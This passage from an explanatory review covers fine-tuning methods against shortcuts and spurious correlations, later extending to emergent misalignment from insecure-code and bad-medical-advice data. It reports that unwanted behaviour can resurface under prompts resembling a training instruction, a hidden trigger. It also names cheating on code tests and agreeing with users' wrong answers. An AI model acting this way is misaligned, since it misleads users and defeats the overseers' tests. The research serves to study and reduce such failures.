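They suspect that recent commercial models have done the same, because many copies of CLadder are on the web. Removing the description of the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing the probabilities left them 11 to 21 points above chance. Ordinary pretraining bias could also explain this, since the questions in this experiment were about familiar events. And if the models had learned the program's patterns, the talent-and-effort type should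 have been the easiest, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored only 58.6% on it.

As a further check, Clarke and colleagues tested the models on CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions with abstract names. Every commercial model scored close to 50%, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.2% and the random forest scored 79.1%. It's odd that such different commercial models all do no better than guessing where a simple classifier succeeds, so the questions or their labels may be unusual.

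### Newer models and related methods

No one seems to have repeated CAPT on a model from 2026, and it is now less needed on these two tests. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on all four of CLadder's published sets, including those with swapped and invented events. Vamosi had earlier measured 84.2% for Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and 78.0% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The closest recent evidence on deduction is from *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), in which GPT-5 averaged 99.9% on logic problems up to 11 steps deep. Those aren't PrOntoQA questions, but GPT-4o's 67% is clearly out of date as a measure of leading models.

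Irrelevant details of a name can still change newer models' answers when the models don't use reasoning. Clarke and colleagues deleted one word at a time from CLadder questions and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. The model answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong after they cut "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different events, it was right 8% of the time.

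*AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to school mathematics, replacing the numbers in a problem with symbols. The model writes its solution in symbols, and an equation solver then puts the numbers back. The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 original problems and on versions with new names and numbers.

| Model and method | Original problems | New names and numbers |
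|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, prompting with examples | 38.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, supervised fine-tuning only | 36.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, full AbstRaL | 44.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompting with examples | 95.0 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 82.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full AbstRaL | 91.0 | 90.2 |

The full method adds reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and solutions close to the expected formula. Both models did worse with supervised fine-tuning alone, which is all that CAPT uses, than with prompting. Gao and colleagues suggest that this training also teaches the model the particular context of each training problem. The 7-billion-weight model became more robust but, like Qwen under CAPT, scored lower on the original problems, perhaps because it had memorised some of them.

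AbstRaL may depend less on outside help than CAPT does. Its main experiments used the much larger Llama 3.3 70B to identify the numbers in each problem, but when the small models did every step themselves, their scores fell by a point or less.

### When the name matters

PrOntoQA questions contain all the facts a model needs, so replacing "tabby" with "K" removes nothing important. Clinical notes, however, leave out much that the reader is expected to know. For example, amoxicillin is unsafe for a patient allergic to penicillin because it is a penicillin, but a note may not say so. If the question becomes "The patient is allergic to K. Is R safe?", a model can't work out the answer because it can't tell that R is a type of K. Gui and Ji acknowledge that their method may suppress useful context, and that it has been tried only on questions with two possible answers.

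Replacing drug names with symbols would remove the reliance on name endings that Mo and colleagues measured, but it would also prevent the model from using anything else it has learned about the drug. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead aim to break the link between a feature and the task while keeping the feature in the model. This suits cases where the same word is informative in one question and misleading in another.

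A hospital could still use random symbols selectively. The names of hospitals and doctors rarely bear on how ill a patient is, so replacing them would remove the clue in the letterhead and lose little useful information. The hospital could keep drug names, or state the relevant fact alongside the symbol, as in "R, a penicillin". Someone would have to decide in advance which names matter, and templates and habits of phrasing would still reveal where a note came from.

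### Showing the model domain text earlier

The remaining option is to leave the text unchanged but train the model on it earlier. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, argues in a 2026 post, *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, that organisations should mix their specialised data into pretraining instead of saving all of it for fine-tuning. The evidence comes from a research paper of the same title by the company's team (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026).

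They pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens of general text. In some runs, between 0.1% and 5% of those tokens came from a specialised dataset of about 300 million tokens, covering symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. At 5%, training repeated the dataset about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same specialised data until the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

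Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The models also lost less general knowledge and scored up to 6 points higher on multiple-choice mathematics questions and 4 on music theory. Mixing general text back in during fine-tuning helped the models without early exposure, but they still did worse than the models with it.

The company's post overstates one result. It says that on proofs the billion-weight model beat an ordinary 3-billion-weight model "by 33%". The paper reports that early exposure closed 133% of the gap between the ordinary small and large models. Combined with the 1.5% gain, that implies the small model's loss with early exposure was only about 0.4% lower than the large model's.

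Most hospitals and law firms have too little text for mixing it into pretraining to work. With 3 million tokens of music, the benefit shrank as pretraining got longer and could turn into harm, because the model saw the same text too many times. With 30 million tokens, adding the specialised text only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better. A thousand clinical notes of 1,000 tokens each come to 1 million tokens, less than the smallest dataset in the study. Even if these notes made up only 0.1% of a 200-billion-token pretraining run, the model would see each one 200 times.

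Baek and colleagues measured loss, forgetting and accuracy, but not reliance on shortcuts. Their held-out text came from the same datasets as the training text, so using a shortcut such as the letterhead would improve a model's score, as it would on any in-distribution test.

Early exposure might reduce some shortcuts and strengthen others. The models overfitted less during fine-tuning, so they may have learned fewer chance patterns that don't hold in new text from the same source. But repeating Northgate's notes 33 times in pretraining adds no counterexamples, so the letterhead would still predict severity every time. The paper also cites earlier findings that unsafe behaviours learned in pretraining are harder to remove later. If the same is true of shortcuts, a hospital that mixed its notes into pretraining could find the model's reliance on the letterhead harder to correct than if it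 had saved the notes for fine-tuning.

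## Changing how the model is fine-tuned

A team that can't fix its data can change the training procedure instead. Switching from supervised fine-tuning to preference training can't be relied on to help, since Shuieh and colleagues' comparison didn't settle which resists shortcuts better. Other methods target the shortcut more directly, and they differ mainly in what the team must know beforehand. Some need labels showing which examples contain the misleading feature, some need only a description of the unwanted behaviour, and some need no information about it.

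### Training for the worst-off group

Suppose the health service has recorded which hospital each note came from. Every note then belongs to one of four groups: severe or not severe, from Northgate or Southgate. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all the notes. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, lowers the loss of whichever group the model handles worst:

minimise, over the weights θ, the largest L_g(θ) among the groups g

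Here L_g is the average loss on group g. A model that uses only the letterhead and gives its answers a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11 on notes that fit the shortcut and 2.30 on the counterexamples, for an average of 0.33 over all notes. A model that uses the symptoms and is right 85% of the time with 85% confidence has a loss of 0.42 in every group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours the letterhead model (0.33 against 0.42), while group DRO minimises the largest group loss, so it favours the symptom model (0.42 against 2.30).

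Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training data. If a model memorises all 1,000 notes, its loss is close to zero in every group, including the worst, so the method has nothing left to correct. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa et al. (2019) addressed this by penalising large weights more heavily than usual or stopping training early. With these changes, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on an inference task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

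### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the model's internal features into an answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) proposes fine-tuning a model as usual, then retraining only this layer on a small dataset in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. Because the other layers stay fixed, retraining took only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large image models. The health service might need only 50 new notes from each of the four groups.

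The method works only if the model has learned the target feature but given it too little weight. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this on four image tasks and two text tasks in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. One image task was to tell land birds from water birds when the background usually matched the bird. Accuracy on the worst group was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Retraining the last layer of each model on balanced held-out data changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%.

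The text tasks, which used BERT, gave similar results. After last-layer retraining, no group-based method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any task. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mostly changes how much weight the model gives to features that ordinary training also learns. This affects how much labelling is needed, because group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the small balanced set.

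Retraining the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have dropped. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by training the new classifier on selected features from all the layers. The evidence that last-layer retraining removes bias from pretraining is also weaker. When Salman and colleagues trained only the last layer on images with a randomly placed yellow square, the bias from pretraining survived. Izmailov and colleagues tested last-layer retraining on models in which ordinary fine-tuning had already adapted every layer to the task.

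### How fine-tuning distorts good features

If nobody has labelled the groups, a team can try to keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one. This may help because fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model scores severity as

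score = v × (b₁ × lactate + b₂ × confusion)

and the right score is lactate plus confusion. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, which is ideal. The last layer, v, is new and starts at 0. All the fine-tuning notes come from a ward where the patients are sedated, so the notes never record confusion and that feature is always 0.

If the team trains only v, it rises to 1 and the model is right everywhere. If the team trains all three numbers, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model now scores every note from the ward correctly. But b₂ is still 1, because the notes never recorded confusion, so confusion has a total weight of 0.79 instead of 1, and the model will underrate confused patients on another ward.

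Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks, then tested it on ten image datasets. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% out-of-distribution (OOD), while training only the last layer averaged 83% and 66%. They propose training the last layer first, then the whole network. In the example, the first step brings the loss to zero, so the second step changes nothing. In the experiments, the two-step method scored 1 point higher than full fine-tuning in-distribution and 10 points higher OOD, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning did.

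The advantage of training only the last layer depends on good pretrained features and a large shift between the training and test data. With weaker features, or test images very similar to the training images, full fine-tuning did better. Stopping full fine-tuning early didn't help, because it didn't match last-layer training on the shifted data at any stage.

All of these experiments used image models with a new output layer. A language model that answers with a word, such as "severe", can reuse the output layer it learned in pretraining. It therefore starts closer to a good solution, and fine-tuning may distort its features less.

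### Averaging the weights before and after

A team can also fine-tune normally and then move the model part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average each weight before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

Setting α to 0 gives the pretrained model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when there is no reason to choose another value. The average is a single model of the same size, so running it takes no more compute.

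They worked mainly with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that can classify pictures before any fine-tuning. On five altered versions of the ImageNet test, averaging raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods. On six other kinds of shift, including satellite images from new places and frames from videos, it gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lost at most 0.3 on the original data. They also found that small changes in training settings greatly affected robustness, and that in-distribution accuracy alone wasn't enough to identify the best settings.

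Staying close to the pretrained model protects against fine-tuning bias, because that bias is part of the change fine-tuning makes to the weights. It also preserves pretraining bias, which the pretrained model already contains. In the earlier example with two cues, fine-tuning moved the weights on the hospital, the condition and the template from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.6, 0.7, 0.3). Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gives (0.6, 0.55, 0.15), which halves the template's weight but leaves the hospital's unchanged. When both cues mislead, the score is −0.2, the same as before averaging.

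Averaging can restore a bias that fine-tuning removed. If the notes contained enough counterexamples to move the weights on the hospital and the condition from (0.6, 0.4) to (0, 1), averaging the two sets of weights would give (0.3, 0.7), which restores half of the pretraining bias. The two-step method is less likely to restore the bias because it still trains every layer, but it also starts from the pretrained features and tends to keep them.

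### Causal fine-tuning

In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead compare the pretrained model's representation of a text with the fine-tuned model's and treat whatever the two share as the meaningful content. If most positive reviews in the fine-tuning data contain the string "amazon.xxx", the fine-tuned model learns to associate the string with praise. The pretrained model doesn't make this association, so it isn't part of what the two share.

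The method trains three parts together. One learns a summary, C, that comes out nearly the same from either model's representation. Another learns a summary of surface features, Φ, from the first layer of the fine-tuned model. The third predicts the label y from both. To answer a question about a text x, the model keeps C from that text but replaces Φ with surface features from other texts x′, and averages the results:

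P(y | do(x)) = average over x′ of P(y | C(x), Φ(x′))

The term do(x) means that someone has set the text, so hidden causes linking its surface features to the label no longer matter. The team used 20 random replacements for each text.

They tested this on BERT with Amazon and Yelp reviews, using 5,000 examples per class. In two tests they linked common words such as "and" to the label, and in a third they linked the name of the website to it. The link held in 90% of the training examples. The table shows F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The first figure in each cell is for test data in which the link still holds in 90% of examples, and the second is for test data in which it holds in only 10%.

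| Method | Common words, Yelp | Common words, Amazon | Website name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.9 → 49.2 | 92.4 → 49.3 | 91.4 → 37.8 |
| Averaging before and after | 93.2 → 55.9 | 92.5 → 50.4 | 91.3 → 31.8 |
| Averaging along the training path | 92.8 → 62.9 | 92.2 → 59.8 | 91.3 → 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 93.0 → 58.4 | 92.4 → 56.4 | 90.6 → 49.2 |

Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning helped with the common words but hurt with the website name. Yu and colleagues suggest that the method was sensitive to the value of α, which they left at 0.5. Another possible reason is that BERT, unlike CLIP, can't do the task before fine-tuning, so averaging mixes in weights that are of little use for the task.

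Causal fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 7 to 11 points when the link had reversed, but averaging the weights from several stages of training did better on the common words. As the paper reports, causal fine-tuning overtook this simpler method when the planted pattern was four or eight times as strong, though never by more than 1.3 points. With causal fine-tuning, the score on the website test still fell from 90.6 to 49.2, whereas a model that ignored the cue would score about the same on both kinds of test data.

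Both the replacement step and the comparison with the pretrained model matter. The method scored only 15.1 on the reversed website test when it predicted from C and Φ without replacing Φ. It scored 37.2, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, when it used two copies of the fine-tuned representation instead of comparing with the pretrained model. This second result points to the method's main weakness, which is that it will treat an association as meaningful content if both representations contain it, as they will if the pretrained model already associates Amazon with praise.

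### GRASP

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the shortcut in the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. They argue that an incidental property such as tone pushes the weights the same way in every example. If so, that push should be the largest single component of the total change. Their method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), finds this component and stops the model from learning it.

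It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces in order of size. For a LoRA update ΔW,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each piece detects one pattern in the layer's input (v) and adds one pattern to its output (u). The number σ gives the size of the piece. The method then has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix that LoRA changed, save u₁ and v₁, the top singular vectors, as the suspected shortcut. Discard the fine-tuned weights.
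3. Start again from the pretrained model with the same data. At every step, subtract the suspected direction from each gradient g before updating the weights:

g ← g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ

If u₁ and v₁ are both (1, 0), a gradient with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4) becomes one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 4). The weights can still change in every other direction, so the model can learn the task.

The mathematical argument makes three assumptions about the spurious and task parts of the gradient for each example i.

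The spurious part must be coherent, meaning that it equals αᵢ u_S v_Sᵀ. The direction u_S v_Sᵀ is the same for every example, and only the positive strength αᵢ varies, with an average of ᾱ.

The task must be complex. Its part of the gradient is an average, μ_T, plus variation of typical size τ between examples. The average is spread about equally over r_T directions, so no single direction contains more than 1/√r_T of the size of μ_T.

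Finally, the link between the property and the task must be unlikely under the pretrained model, so that it produces large gradients. In symbols, ᾱ must be much larger than both ‖μ_T‖, the size of the average task gradient, and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples.

Under these assumptions, the first theorem puts a lower limit on how well the top singular vectors match the true spurious direction:

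|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖ / (ᾱ√r_T) − O(τ / (ᾱ√N))

The left side is 1 for a perfect match. The last term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the middle term doesn't. If the spurious push is five times as large as the task's push and the task covers 16 directions, the middle term is 0.1, so with plenty of data the match is at least about 0.9. If the spurious push is half as large as the task's, the middle term is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. A second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, the subtraction removes nearly all of the spurious part and at most about 1/√r_T of the task part.

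### What GRASP achieved

The team ran three tests, two on datasets that cause emergent misalignment and one on the right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The table compares GRASP with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

| Training data and model size | Unwanted effect, ordinary | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32 billion weights | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% misaligned | 93.9% | 92.3% |
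| Bad medical advice, 1.5 billion | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% misaligned | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial advice, 1.5 billion | 0.137 shift to the right | 0.061 shift to the right | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

In fine-tuning on insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the ordinary model's task score, which measures how often the model wrote vulnerable code. The misalignment rate excludes incoherent answers. With those included, it was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and still zero with GRASP. The 98% comparison slightly favours GRASP, because the GRASP model made three passes through the data and the ordinary one about two. After two passes, GRASP scored 86.2%, or 92% of the ordinary model's score.

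In the medical experiment, misaligned answers fell roughly fivefold, from about 22 in 800 to about four, but the starting rate was low. The task score measures how closely the model reproduced the subtly wrong medical advice in its training data, so a high score doesn't indicate good medical advice.

The financial test is the most realistic, since people wrote the text for their own purposes. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,385 right-leaning documents and 1,022 neutral ones, then scored 600 answers on topics such as immigration, using a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The average rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 0.397 with GRASP, which more than halved the drift. But the model gave better financial advice before any fine-tuning, when it scored 1.69. GRASP undid only part of the damage from this dataset, and a team with these results would do better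 not to fine-tune on it.

### Where GRASP fails

GRASP always subtracts the largest direction, whether or not it is a shortcut. If the shortcut is weak or the task is simple, the largest direction could be the task itself. For example, deciding whether a note is severe might use only one main direction. In the earlier model with two features, the letterhead's first push on the weights was 0.8 and the symptoms' was 0.7. Putting these numbers into the theorem gives a lower limit of −0.75, which guarantees nothing. The counterexamples also push against the letterhead, which breaks the assumption that every example pushes the same way.

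The three tests avoided these difficulties. The team chose datasets in which a single tone or attitude ran through a varied task, and none of the tests involved a classifier with a cue like the letterhead. Anyone considering the method can first check whether the first singular value is much larger than the second. On average, the first was 2.3 times as large as the second for the medical data and 2.8 times as large for the financial data. A large gap shows that one direction dominates, but someone still has to work out what that direction does.

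GRASP also can't remove a bias that the base model already has. The subtraction holds u₁ᵀWv₁ near its pretrained value, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues intend this, because the pretrained model may use that direction for legitimate purposes. But if the base model already associates Northgate with severe illness along that direction, GRASP would also stop counterexamples from correcting the association there. And if the fine-tuning data matches what the model already predicts, the gradients are small, so GRASP may not find the direction.

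### Removing a labelled concept

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires someone to identify the unwanted concept first. They look for directions in the model's internal activity that represent it, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activity varies most. During fine-tuning, the method removes the chosen direction d from the activity h at selected layers:

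h ← h − (h · d) d

The model then can't use the concept to lower its loss, so training is unlikely to strengthen it. After training, the removal stops and the model runs normally.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on insecure code. Using principal components, CAFT left 0.5% of answers misaligned and scored 84.8% on the task. Using a sparse autoencoder, it left 2.4% misaligned and scored 87.3%. GRASP left none misaligned after two passes and scored 86.2%. Its advantage over CAFT with principal components is therefore small, at 1.4 percentage points on the task and about four misaligned answers in 800.

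Another comparison tested the value of labels by keeping GRASP's subtraction but taking the direction from answers that a judge had labelled as aligned or misaligned. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass but rose to 3.3% after two, as the model learned the same behaviour in other ways. The unlabelled direction remained more effective.

The medical test was less favourable to GRASP. When the team removed GRASP's direction from the activity during training, as CAFT does, misalignment was higher (1.3% against 0.5%), but so was the task score (2.85 against 2.28). Removing it only when the model was in use cut misalignment to 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused to answer 65 of 800 questions.

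### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting requires only a description of the unwanted behaviour. Developers instruct the model in the training prompts to behave that way, then leave out the instruction when people use the model. Two groups developed the idea at the same time and gave their papers the same main title.

This counterintuitive idea follows from how training works. Training adjusts the model most when the model gives the words in the training data a low probability, so an instruction that makes an unwanted word likely reduces the adjustment. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, the model is less likely to adopt it in general. This may also be why training on insecure code didn't cause emergent misalignment when the user had asked for the code for teaching.

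In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on an ordinary spurious correlation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite pattern. One of their instructions told the model that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others.

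The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, on average over at least 10 training runs. Instructions that named the wrong category, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the content of the instruction matters. The team could also predict how well an instruction would work in training from how strongly it made the original model favour ambiance, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests, where the unwanted behaviours were cheating on code tests, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and writing abusive replies.

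Small changes in an instruction's wording can make a large difference. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced its tendency to agree with wrong answers, but "respond as if" was much less effective. The model trained on restaurant reviews also relied more on ambiance than an ordinary model did when later instructed to do so.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used larger models, including GPT-4.1. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, training prompts that told the model it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour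 in each dataset. However, after training, a system prompt about code security could still bring out misaligned answers.

That weakness is more serious than it first appeared. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that the unwanted behaviour can return when a prompt merely resembles the training instruction. Even the prompt "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" can trigger it. The model seems to have learned to behave badly under certain conditions, which an ordinary test won't reveal. By analogy, a clinic that trained a model with an instruction about Northgate could bring the shortcut back by telling the model not to assume that Northgate's patients are severely ill.

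Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with a separate LoRA correction, which they call an inoculation adapter. They train it on examples of the unwanted behaviour, keep it attached and fixed while the model learns the task, and then remove it. This works even when no prompt can produce the behaviour, for example because the model refuses to write hate speech. In three tests, the team detected no hidden triggers added by the basic version.

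They also compared the adapters with inoculation prompting, CAFT and two other methods in nine tests, on models with up to 70 billion weights. One of these two methods adds a vector for the unwanted behaviour to the model's activity during training. The other penalises changes to the model's predictions on neutral text, another way of staying close to the pretrained model. On average, the adapters gave the best trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted behaviour and keeping the wanted one. CAFT and the penalty did worse than inoculation prompting, and the penalty was weakest overall. But the margins of error were wide and results varied greatly between tests. The basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted behaviour but lost more of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting.

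The penalty was also at a disadvantage in the tests, because the wanted behaviour, such as answering in French, had to generalise to new subjects. A method that limits all such generalisation might be acceptable to a hospital that needs its model only for clinical notes.

### Choosing a method

Most of these methods target spurious correlations that fine-tuning adds. To correct a bias from pretraining, a team needs data that contradicts it or a method, such as CAPT, that hides the misleading words. Group DRO can help if the labelled groups include cases that contradict the bias. The last column of the table below gives the largest model in the tests above.

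| Method | What it must know | Source of bias it addresses | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training example | Either, if the groups cover the cue | One run, plus tuning | BERT |
| Last-layer retraining | Groups in a small balanced dataset | Mainly fine-tuning | One run, plus minutes | BERT for text |
| Last layer first, then all layers | Nothing | Fine-tuning | Slightly more than one run | Image models only |
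| Averaging before and after | Nothing | Fine-tuning | One run | BERT for text, larger image models |
| Causal fine-tuning | Nothing | Fine-tuning | One run with a second copy of the model | BERT |
| GRASP | Nothing, but the shortcut must dominate | Fine-tuning | Two runs | 32 billion weights |
| CAFT | A direction that represents the concept | Fine-tuning | One run, plus finding the direction | 70 billion weights |
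| Inoculation prompting | A description of the behaviour | Fine-tuning | One run | GPT-4.1, size unpublished |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples of the behaviour | Fine-tuning | One run, plus training the adapter | 70 billion weights |
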